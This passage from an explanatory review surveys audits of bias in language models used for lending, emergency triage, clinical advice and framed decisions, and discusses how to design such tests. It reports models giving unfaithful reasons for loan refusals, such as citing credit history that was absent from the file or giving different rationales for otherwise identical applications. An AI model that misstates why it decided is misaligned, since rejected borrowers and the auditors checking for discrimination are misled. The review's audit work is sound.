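The models also had to choose from the nine HMDA codes to explain each refusal. Agarwal and colleagues compared these reasons in pairs where the model had refused both versions. Mistral gave significantly more reasons for the minority-tract version in 12 of the 15 combinations. In New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It cited "other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract refusals and 7.7% of the White-tract refusals.

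The other models added different reasons:

| Model | Reason added more often | Tracts compared | Minority-tract version | White-tract version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Credit history | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Incomplete application | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |

The finance model listed credit history as a problem, although the files contained no credit information. The objection to the collateral is a little easier to understand, since a neighborhood can affect what a house will sell for, but the loan-to-value ratio was the same in both versions.

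Agarwal and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with the original lender's using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "other", the score is one third. Average scores were between 0.21 and 0.40. The models lacked much of what the lender knew, so low scores are unsurprising. But three of the models usually matched the lender slightly less well on the minority-tract version, even though that was the one the lender had seen. The extra reasons were therefore mostly not ones the lender had given.

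These differences matter to borrowers who want to reapply, because US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, and applicants use them to decide what to fix. Someone refused because of debt might pay off a car loan, while someone refused because of collateral might save for a larger down payment. If the collateral problem doesn't exist, that person could save for a year and be refused again. Applicants whose stated reason is "Other" don't learn what to fix or dispute.

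A long list of reasons isn't much better. Official guidance says that giving more than four is unlikely to help, and Qwen averaged between 4.5 and 6. A short list can also mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when several problems are each enough for a refusal, fixing only one doesn't change the decision. A borrower who is told about the debt but not about a second such problem will be refused again after paying off the car.

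The stated reason also matters for detecting discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that if a lender's stated reasons don't have to match its real ones, it can give an innocent reason for a refusal based on race. A language model can produce such a reason without anyone intending it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

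In Agarwal and colleagues' test, the model had to give its decision before its reasons, so the written reasons could not have influenced it. A lender can check a stated reason by correcting the problem in the file and running the file again. If the model gives debt as the reason but still refuses the loan after the debt falls to a comfortable level, the reason was false or incomplete. The lender should do this for both versions of a pair, since the reasons may be less reliable for one neighborhood than for the other.

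### What the anti-bias instructions changed

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the test with three different instructions. In the first, they told the model to be fair and to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the second, they told it to use only the applicant's finances and said that the neighborhood's demographics "must not influence your decision or reason codes." In the third, they cast the model as a fair-lending examiner and warned that a decision influenced by those demographics would be illegal.

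The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-tract version, averaged over the 15 combinations.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighborhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

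The second wording came closest to reducing the gap in every model. It more than halved the gap for Llama-3.1-8B and raised it only for Qwen, by half a point. The examiner role widened the gap in three of the four models.

The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusals. With no instruction, the models cited "other" significantly more often for the minority-tract version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. This rose to 35 under the legal instruction and 29 under the examiner role, but fell to 15 when the prompt told the models to ignore the neighborhood. Under the legal instruction, Qwen gave fewer specific reasons for minority-tract versions and cited "other" more often in all 15 of its combinations. A lender that added this instruction to make the model fairer would therefore tell these applicants less about why they were refused.

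Even the second wording had the side effect of making Llama-3.1-8B cite credit history more often for minority-tract versions, in 10 of 15 combinations. The model had shown no such difference without an instruction.

Instructions worked better in Bowen and colleagues' audit of GPT-4 Turbo. Telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. The two audits used different models and cues, so the contrast doesn't establish that instructions work better in large models. Agarwal and colleagues also used a single chat format for every prompt. It was not the native format for Llama, Mistral or Qwen, which may have weakened the instructions. They recommend repeating the test with each model's own format.

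### How far the neighborhood result extends

All four models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the general-purpose ones date from 2024. A lender choosing a model at the end of 2026 would probably pick a larger, newer one. The results are still relevant to a firm that runs a small model on its own computers to keep customers' data private.

The gaps are probably larger than they would be among ordinary applicants, because lenders had refused every application in the set, leaving few strong ones that a model would approve in any neighborhood. Bowen and colleagues found larger racial gaps for riskier loans, which is consistent with this. Every application also came from a minority tract, so the White-tract version was always the altered one. Changing some applications from White tracts to minority tracts would show whether the gap depends on the original tract.

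Tract incomes were matched only to within 10%, so if the White tracts were usually slightly richer, some of the gap could be a response to income. A difference that small seems unlikely to account for a 20-point gap, but it might account for some of the small ones. Giving both versions exactly the same tract income would settle this. Comparing two majority-White tracts with slightly different incomes would show how strongly the models respond to income alone.

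Sparse files may have added to the effect. The models saw no credit score, savings or employment history, so the neighborhood was a large part of the information they had. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave models 1,500 pairs of mortgage files that included credit scores and differed only in the applicant's name. They found no racial gap in the decisions of Google's Gemma 3, and they report that their main findings also held for Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in the neighborhood audit. The two tests differed in several ways, so this doesn't show that the credit scores explain the different results. Still, a lender can't rule out a gap between neighborhoods just because a test with names found none.

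### Can a neighborhood be a legitimate input?

The home secures the loan, so a lender has reason to care what it could sell for. Flood risk and falling local prices affect the sale price, so changing either in a file may properly change the decision. The neighborhood's minority share measures neither. If it predicts prices in some city, the lender can use the prices themselves. Using minority share instead would penalize the applicant for the race of the neighbors, which US law would likely treat as racial discrimination. A panel labeling these pairs would have good grounds to call a change in minority share invariant, meaning that it should not change the decision.

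Tract income is harder to classify. It may help predict future house prices, but it describes the neighbors rather than the borrower, whose own income is already in the file. In a segregated city, it also correlates with race. A panel might reasonably label it agnostic and report the pairs that differ in tract income separately.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their test as one of proxies because the files never stated the applicant's race, but the files did give the minority share as a number, which signals race much more plainly than an address does. A lender can delete that number. A model may still infer from the address that a neighborhood is mostly Black, so the lender should then test whether changing the address, while keeping the appraisal and local price trend the same, changes the decision.

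### Newer models

Audits of newer models have found smaller gaps, often in the other direction. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five models favored women by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6 points more often in one comparison. Two Gemma models favored applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The method reports only influences that rarely appear in the models' reasoning, so it can miss a bias that appears there openly.

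In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to score an application for a $10,000 consumer loan from 0 to 100. The finances stayed the same while the applicant's stated race, gender, age, citizenship and education varied. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than White ones on average, though Claude Sonnet 5 scored them lower. A degree raised the score by 1.54 points. White men without degrees averaged 75.87, and Black women with degrees averaged 2.94 points more. The lender's cutoff determines how many decisions such a difference would change. The test used only one set of finances, so the pattern may not hold for weaker or stronger borrowers.

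Vohra and Ravikiran's name audit tested Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro on lending. The models rated Black-named applicants 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, but no lending gap remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *AgentFairBench* (2026) also found no effect of names in lending, but treats that as evidence only against a large effect.

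A model can reach a fair final decision and still treat applicants unequally earlier in the process. Toles and colleagues added deposits that differed only in the sender's name to bank statements, then asked seven models which deposits could have come from abroad. The models flagged 15.7% of the added deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every name written in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. Writing those names in Latin letters reduced the rate across all seven models from 92.4% to 52.9%.

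The question was only what "could be" foreign, and an unfamiliar script may be weak evidence of that. But an underwriter who follows up on each flag will ask some applicants for far more paperwork because of who sends them money. Auditors can count these extra requests as well as refusals. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) takes this approach in simulated underwriting, tracking scores and scrutiny along with approvals.

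No published audit appears to cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 in credit decisions. No one appears to have repeated the neighborhood test on a frontier model of any generation, so it is unknown whether the gaps that Agarwal and colleagues found would persist in the models a large lender is most likely to buy.

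## Triage and clinical advice: same symptoms, different patient or wording

In emergency triage, a nurse decides how soon each arriving patient should see a doctor. Many American hospitals use the five-level Emergency Severity Index, in which level 1 patients need life-saving treatment immediately and level 5 patients can safely wait. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, which can leave somebody with a heart attack in the waiting room. Overtriage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which takes staff and beds away from sicker people.

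Medical decisions are harder to score than job or loan decisions, where it is usually obvious what the applicant wants. Extra medical care can do harm. A higher place in the queue helps one patient but delays the others, and an unnecessary scan or operation may hurt the patient who gets it. An auditor who finds a gap between two groups therefore still has to work out which group got the worse decision.

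### Twelve identities for each patient

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) started with 205 emergency patients from the public part of MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. They made twelve versions of each patient with the same complaint and vital signs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. After they dropped patients with mostly missing data, 2,280 versions remained. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, run at temperature zero, then assigned each version a triage level.

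Lee and colleagues assumed that sex and race should not change the level, because the index's guidelines have no rules about them. They acknowledge that sex sometimes matters clinically, so some of the changes may be justified.

The table shows the average level for men and women, and the largest gap between any two of the twelve identities. A lower level means faster care.

| Model | Men | Women | Largest gap | Significant effects |
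|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.48 | 2.49 | 0.06 | Race |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 2.86 | 2.87 | 0.08 | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 2.65 | 0.66 | Sex and race |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 3.06 | 0.30 | Race |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.59 | 2.44 | 0.63 | Sex and race |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.95 | 2.68 | 0.57 | Sex and race |
| o3-mini | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0.07 | None |

All three models whose ratings changed with the patient's sex gave women higher priority than men. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap was between Native Hawaiian women, at 2.38, and White men, at 3.05, which is equivalent to moving two-thirds of the patients by one level. But the order of the groups depended on the model. GPT-4o put American Indian patients last and rated White men close to the average.

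Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training may have caused these preferences, and Gao and colleagues suggest the same for hiring. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the opposite preference in Young and Matthews's triage audit, more often ranking women as less urgent.

Making the models reason in writing before they answered reduced most of the gaps. GPT-4o-mini's largest gap fell from 0.66 to 0.23, and Claude 3 Sonnet no longer showed a significant effect of sex or race. But race still affected both GPT-4o models, and sex still affected Claude 3 Haiku.

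The most consistent models were not necessarily good at triage. Identity had no significant effect on OpenAI's o3-mini, but in a separate test on 1,000 patients from the same hospital, it rated 43% of them as less urgent than the nurses had. GPT-4o did so for 32%. Nurses make mistakes too, but underestimating urgency is the riskier error, so a hospital would want to know why a model did this so often.

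### Income, housing and insurance

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a much larger audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients.

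Other labels led models to recommend more care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as they should have. These patterns appeared in all nine models. A gay man with a broken wrist is worse off if a model sends him for a psychiatric assessment, even though he gets more care than a straight man with the same fracture.

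Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models: Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They wrote 32 versions of each of 19 cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, and ran each version 25 times on each model. This produced 45,600 responses, each with a list of likely diagnoses and a treatment plan.

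In 11 of the 19 cases, changing at least one of these details significantly changed the rank of the experts' preferred diagnosis in the models' lists. No group consistently did worse. Education had one of the largest effects in a case of panic attacks, where Qwen included the correct diagnosis among its top three in 98% of responses for patients with a primary school education and 31% for those with a university education.

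Insurance had a more consistent effect. The models referred uninsured patients to other hospitals 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Qwen accounted for most of the difference. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals to treat people who may not be able to pay. A referral could also help an uninsured patient find affordable care, so a panel might reasonably label some of these pairs agnostic, but it should not accept a referral that delays urgent treatment.

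### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested in which kinds of case the diagnosis changes most easily, since averages over many patients don't show this. They prepared 576 descriptions of unmistakable anorexia and 576 with weaker signs that could also suggest another condition, such as depression. A short header gave the patient's gender, race, age, income level, command of English and type of area. Ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, had to name a single diagnosis for each description, giving 11,520 answers in total.

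The models diagnosed anorexia in almost all the clear cases, whoever the patient was. They diagnosed it in only 23.6% of the ambiguous cases, where the header made a large difference. In those cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino and Latina patients, and anorexia in 25.4% of White patients and 46.4% of Asian patients.

McCalla and colleagues report that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression, but that figure is an odds ratio. The diagnosis was given to 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of White patients, a rate two and a half times as high. The effect is still large, because a gap of 37 points means that the diagnosis changed in at least 37% of matched pairs.

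Flips therefore occurred almost entirely in the ambiguous cases. Random variation can explain few of them. When the researchers reran 192 descriptions on eight of the models at a slightly different temperature, 2.5% of the diagnoses changed. Even if all of those changes were in ambiguous cases, only about 5% of the diagnoses in those cases would have changed.

The ten models never diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 answers about ambiguous cases, although they diagnosed it in more than 40% of ambiguous cases overall. McCalla and colleagues say that the clinical text was identical within every matched pair, but models of such different ages and sizes rarely all give the same answer about an uncertain case. Anyone who reuses the published descriptions should first confirm that the White women in them have the same symptoms as the other patients.

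It is also hard to say which group was worse off, because the ambiguous cases have no agreed diagnosis. In one, the patient denies being preoccupied with food or weight, so depression is a reasonable answer. Requiring a single diagnosis probably also widened the gaps. A model that rates anorexia and depression about equally likely could list both if the prompt allowed it.

A different kind of edit produced the same pattern in ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions. Half the cases were clear, with one correct level of urgency, and half were borderline, with two levels that physicians considered acceptable. In some versions, the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. In the borderline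 cases, 13.3% of answers shifted in these versions, compared with 3.3% in the others, but playing down the symptoms had no significant effect in the clear cases.

Nearly all of the shifted answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. A relative's impression may also be weak evidence of how ill someone is, so not every shift was a fault. Still, clinicians are most likely to want a second opinion on borderline cases, so an audit of only textbook cases would miss most of the flips that affect clinicians.

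### When should two answers differ?

Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, asked GPT-4o 84 pairs of questions about patients with serious illnesses in July 2024. The two questions in a pair differed in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis, or in several of these. For each pair, three physicians judged whether the ideal answers should differ, how GPT-4o's answers differed, and whether they showed bias.

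The three physicians agreed that justified differences between the answers were rare, but they agreed little on which pairs had them. In 91% of their ratings, they said that the answers should not differ, and all three said so for 67 of the 84 pairs. Two graders who chose "should not differ" 91% of the time at random would still agree 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). After correction for chance, the physicians' agreement was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

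One pair of questions was about whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain. GPT-4o said yes for both the White and the Hispanic patient, so a test that compared only the decisions would have found no difference. But for the White patient, it went on to discuss doses, side effects and any history of substance use disorders, while for the Hispanic patient, it recommended considering "cultural factors" and addressing fears of addiction. All three physicians said that the answers should have been the same and that the one for the Hispanic patient relied on a stereotype. Two of them also saw a risk that it would lead a doctor to withhold the drugs.

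The physicians had different thresholds for calling an answer biased. In 57% of the pairs, at least one physician found bias, but a majority found it in only 15%. An audit of written advice should report both figures, since either one alone would be misleading.

In another pair, the dying patient was 30 years old in one version and 90 in the other. Both should get pain relief, but a doctor would usually start the older patient on a lower dose. A tester should therefore label the decision to treat as invariant and the starting dose as dependent.

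### Typos, tone and extra spaces

Patients also word their messages to a clinic's chatbot differently. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed 225 patient messages in nine ways. Most of the messages were posts from a medical forum on Reddit, and the rest were questions from cancer patients. The researchers collected 6,750 answers each from GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They then used the smaller Llama model to determine whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a resource such as a test.

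The table shows how often the advice about managing at home changed, and how often a change meant telling a patient who needed more care to stay at home. The figures are percentage points above the rates the researchers found when they reran the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
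| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

A dramatic tone had the largest effect, but this is one of the harder results to interpret. The smaller Llama model rewrote those messages and may have changed more than the tone, although the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. The results for extra spaces and letter case are more convincing because a simple program made those edits, which can't change a message's meaning.

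Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift toward less care. The shift also affected women more. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all references to gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed. Removing those references may not be enough to protect a woman whose writing style suggests her gender.

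Gourabathina and colleagues also tested the models on about 1,300 written cases, some presented as conversations between a patient and a chatbot. Each edit lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The study shows that advice can change for irrelevant reasons, but the researchers caution that a given edit may not always shift it in the same direction.

Irrelevant medical information can also change a model's response. Ramaswamy and colleagues described to ChatGPT Health a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a specific method in mind. It displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 versions that gave only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results, although normal blood tests don't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

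### One case of chest pain in four versions

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had chest pressure for 40 minutes, the pain is spreading to his left arm, and he is sweating. A nurse would normally assign him triage level 2 and arrange an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within about ten minutes. A hospital could test a model with his file and three edited versions.

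| Version | Difference a clinician should expect | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | None, apart from small changes in phrasing between runs | A level below 2 or no prompt ECG |
| "Man" becomes "woman" | A different cutoff for the blood test for heart damage, if the hospital uses separate ones for each sex | A less urgent level, a later ECG or less concern about a heart attack |
| A line says that he has no health insurance | Information about help with the cost | Fewer tests, or a transfer before a doctor has assessed his heart |
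| He reports the same symptoms in his own words, with typos and an apology for bothering the staff | A question about anything unclear | Advice to rest at home and see how he feels |

Liu and colleagues' results show why the second version needs more than a comparison of triage levels. In one of their emergency cases, experts considered acid reflux the most likely diagnosis and listed a blood clot in the lung third. The Chinese models put reflux at an average position of 3.2 for women and 4.0 for men, and the clot at 6.4 for women and 5.7 for men. A tester who checked only the most likely diagnosis would have concluded that the models served women better, because reflux was higher on their lists. But the clot, which can kill within hours, was lower on women's lists than on men's.

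Changing the man's age to 22 would be a dependent edit, because a heart attack would be much less likely and a clinician would give more weight to other causes. The clinician would still want an ECG, and a model that skipped it would have given the patient's age too much weight.

### Have newer models improved?

Several audits published in 2026 tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their publication dates can be misleading about how new the models are. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct retest. It tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 patient labels. GPT-5's decisions varied with the labels at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and it seemed to do worse on several measures.

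*FairMedQA* (2025) found the opposite with medical questions that have a correct answer. GPT-5 was the least biased model tested. Its accuracy differed by 3 percentage points between demographic groups, compared with over 19 points for the most biased model. Replacing GPT-4.1-Mini with GPT-5-Mini raised the counterfactual fairness score by 12 points.

The type of question could explain the disagreement. When a question has one correct answer, a more capable model finds it more often, whoever the patient is. Many decisions about tests and referrals have several defensible answers, so greater medical knowledge may do less to stop a label from changing the model's decision.

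In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of patient race or sex on triage by ChatGPT Health. It undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the test was too small to rule out a serious racial disparity. The results are compatible with an undertriage rate anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for White patients. In Young and Matthews's audits of other recent models, the patient's identity had no significant effect on pain treatment but clearly affected Gemini-3-Flash's triage ratings.

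The evidence about accuracy is better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer systems on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of the cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These figures don't show whether these systems would give the same advice to two patients with identical symptoms.

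None of these medical audits tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

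## Gain-loss wording, credentials and other rephrasings

Most of the audits in hiring, lending and medicine changed who the person was, but other tests change only the description. For example, they replace a chance of success with a chance of failure, a bank's analyst with a blogger, or a question about approving a claim with one about rejecting it. Some of these edits change a third of the models' answers and others change almost none, and much of the difference comes from how the tester asks the question.

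### The same odds as a gain or a loss

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models on 240 high-stakes decisions, drawn equally from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer matters. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a "60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version a 40% chance that it will not. A neutral version gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Each decision appears in all three versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, so the benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, has 2,880 prompts.

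The models ran at temperature zero. They had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and to score the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers to the gain and loss wordings in 6,644 matched pairs.

The recommendation changed in 2,153 pairs, a flip rate of 32.4%. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 pairs (0.63%), and nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 pairs, the model answered "uncertain" to the gain version and "no" to the loss version. In another 681, it answered "yes" to the gain version and "uncertain" to the loss version. The loss version therefore got less favorable advice in at least 92% of the pairs that changed. Random variation would have produced about as many changes in each direction.

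| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes-no reversal | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, raises the average. The other six average about 27%, and even the most consistent of them changed its advice in more than a fifth of pairs.

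The loss wording raised the risk score most when success was unlikely, by an average of 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. At a 20% chance of success, the loss version gives the chance of failure as 80%, while the gain version gives only the 20% chance of success. A model that reacts mainly to the size of a stated chance of failure would show this pattern, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation. The loss wording also raised the models' confidence scores by 0.79 points at a 20% chance of success but lowered them by 0.14 at 80%, which fits models being more confident in a "no" when the odds are bad and less confident in a "yes" when they are good.

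To measure the noise, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran the gain and loss versions three times each on three of the models. Two runs of the same text disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a run of the gain version and a run of the loss version disagreed 34.3% of the time. At temperature zero, harmless rewordings of the gain version would have been a stricter baseline than repeated runs of the same text, but they would be unlikely to shift the advice so consistently in one direction.

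The conversational prompts also changed which model looked more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 32.6% of pairs on the full benchmark and 14.1% on the conversational prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 22.8% and 32.0%. Some of this reversal may be due to the small number of scenarios, but one set of templates still isn't enough to choose between the two models.

### When "uncertain" becomes "no"

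Most of the scenarios have no correct answer, so the results can't show which wording produced the better advice. Whether the change hurts the user depends on the decision. If the friend's startup has a 20% chance of success, "no" is probably better advice than "uncertain", because the user could lose 40% of their savings. Another user is considering a treatment their doctor recommended for a chronic condition. A "no" might lead this user to give up a useful treatment, while "uncertain" might prompt them to ask the doctor more questions.

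*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares physicians' and models' recommendations. It distinguishes two kinds of error, harm (wrongly recommending or withholding care) and overburden (escalating a case unnecessarily). For the patient with the chronic condition, a mistaken "no" would be harm, while a needless "uncertain" is closer to overburden because it leads to an extra appointment.

In an automated system, the effect depends on how the software handles "uncertain". If a lender sends uncertain files to a loan officer, a change from "uncertain" to "no" replaces a human review with a refusal. Other systems have only two outcomes. If "uncertain" counts as a refusal, the 1,301 changes from "uncertain" to "no" make no difference, but 11 to 13% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs would still end differently. If the system goes ahead unless the model answers "no", 20 to 22% would end differently. Both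 figures are far above the 0.63% rate of direct reversals, so an auditor who counted only those would miss most of the changed outcomes.

The loss wording also made the advice more forceful. Three people who didn't know which wording the model had seen rated the answers in 140 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they rated answers to the loss wording as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and as more directive (3.55 against 3.23). The raters agreed only moderately.

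The user's choice of words could be evidence, as in the cases Sher and McKenzie describe. Someone who writes about the chance of failure may already have doubts. An adviser might reasonably ask about those doubts, but they don't make the treatment less likely to work.

### Names, credentials and phrasing in one test

Basu and Chakraborty compared three kinds of edit in ICE-Guard, a benchmark of 3,000 case descriptions from ten fields. Some pairs of descriptions differ in a name or another identity cue. Others differ in a credential, such as a degree from MIT or from a state university. The rest state the same fact in different words, such as "95% of patients survive the operation" and "5% of patients die". In tests in February 2026, eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to choose from fixed options, such as recommending a candidate for interview or not.

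Changing a credential flipped 5.8% of decisions on average, rephrasing flipped 5.0%, and changing an identity cue flipped 2.2%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers have focused too narrowly on demographics.

| Field | Identity cue | Credential | Phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
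| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Much of the headline effect comes from finance. Without it, the averages fall to 3.9% for credentials, 3.3% for phrasing and 1.9% for identity cues, all below the noise baseline of about 5% that Basu and Chakraborty got from trivial edits. The whole confidence interval lies above 5% in only three of the 30 combinations: credentials in finance, phrasing in finance, and credentials in hiring.

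The 5% baseline is itself doubtful. Changing a name should be at least as likely to flip a decision as changing a comma, yet identity edits flipped fewer than half as many decisions as trivial edits. A single baseline is also unlikely to suit all the models, because their overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B.

The small samples also make the details less reliable. Each model judged only ten pairs in each combination of field and edit, so one flip changes its flip rate by 10 percentage points. Pooling the models gives about 110 answers per combination. But if all the models judged the same ten pairs, those answers aren't independent, and two or three badly matched pairs could produce the whole finance result.

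Comparisons between models are based on about 100 pairs for each kind of edit. Basu and Chakraborty state that identity cues were never a model's worst category. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit that statement, with ten flips on credentials and four on identity cues. The results for GPT-OSS-120B contradict it, with two flips on identity cues and one on each other kind of edit, although a difference of one flip means little.

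Basu and Chakraborty also compared the reasons the models gave before and after each edit. In 80% of the 140 flips, the reasons changed too, and they call these flips "reasoned". These flips could still be due to chance, since a model that happens to pick another option will usually write a reason to match.

ICE-Guard suggests that credentials and phrasing can strongly affect some investment decisions, and that credentials can strongly affect some hiring decisions. It doesn't establish that credentials and phrasing generally matter more than identity cues.

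### When a credential is evidence

One of the finance pairs describes a company with $285 million in revenue, 28% annual growth and a share price of 42 times earnings. One version attributes a "strong buy" rating to JP Morgan's top-rated analyst, and the other attributes it to a retail investor's blog. Basu and Chakraborty give this pair as an example of a flip, with a recommendation to buy in the first version and to hold in the second.

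They count the flip as a fault because the company's figures haven't changed. But a leading analyst may know things about the company that aren't in those few figures. An investor who gave both sources equal weight might be ignoring useful information, so a panel could reasonably label this pair agnostic or even dependent.

A tester can remove most of the ambiguity by stating in the file that both writers used only the published figures and that their past recommendations were equally accurate. If the decision still flipped, the model would probably be responding to prestige alone.

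Degrees raise the same question in hiring. Admission to a selective university tells an employer something about a recent graduate, but much less about an accountant with fifteen years of experience. A tester could swap the university's name in both kinds of application. A model that used the degree as evidence should change its decision less often for the experienced accountant. If it changed its decision just as often, it would be giving the university's name too much weight. Admission also depends partly on family background, so even a sensible use of the degree can act as a proxy for class.

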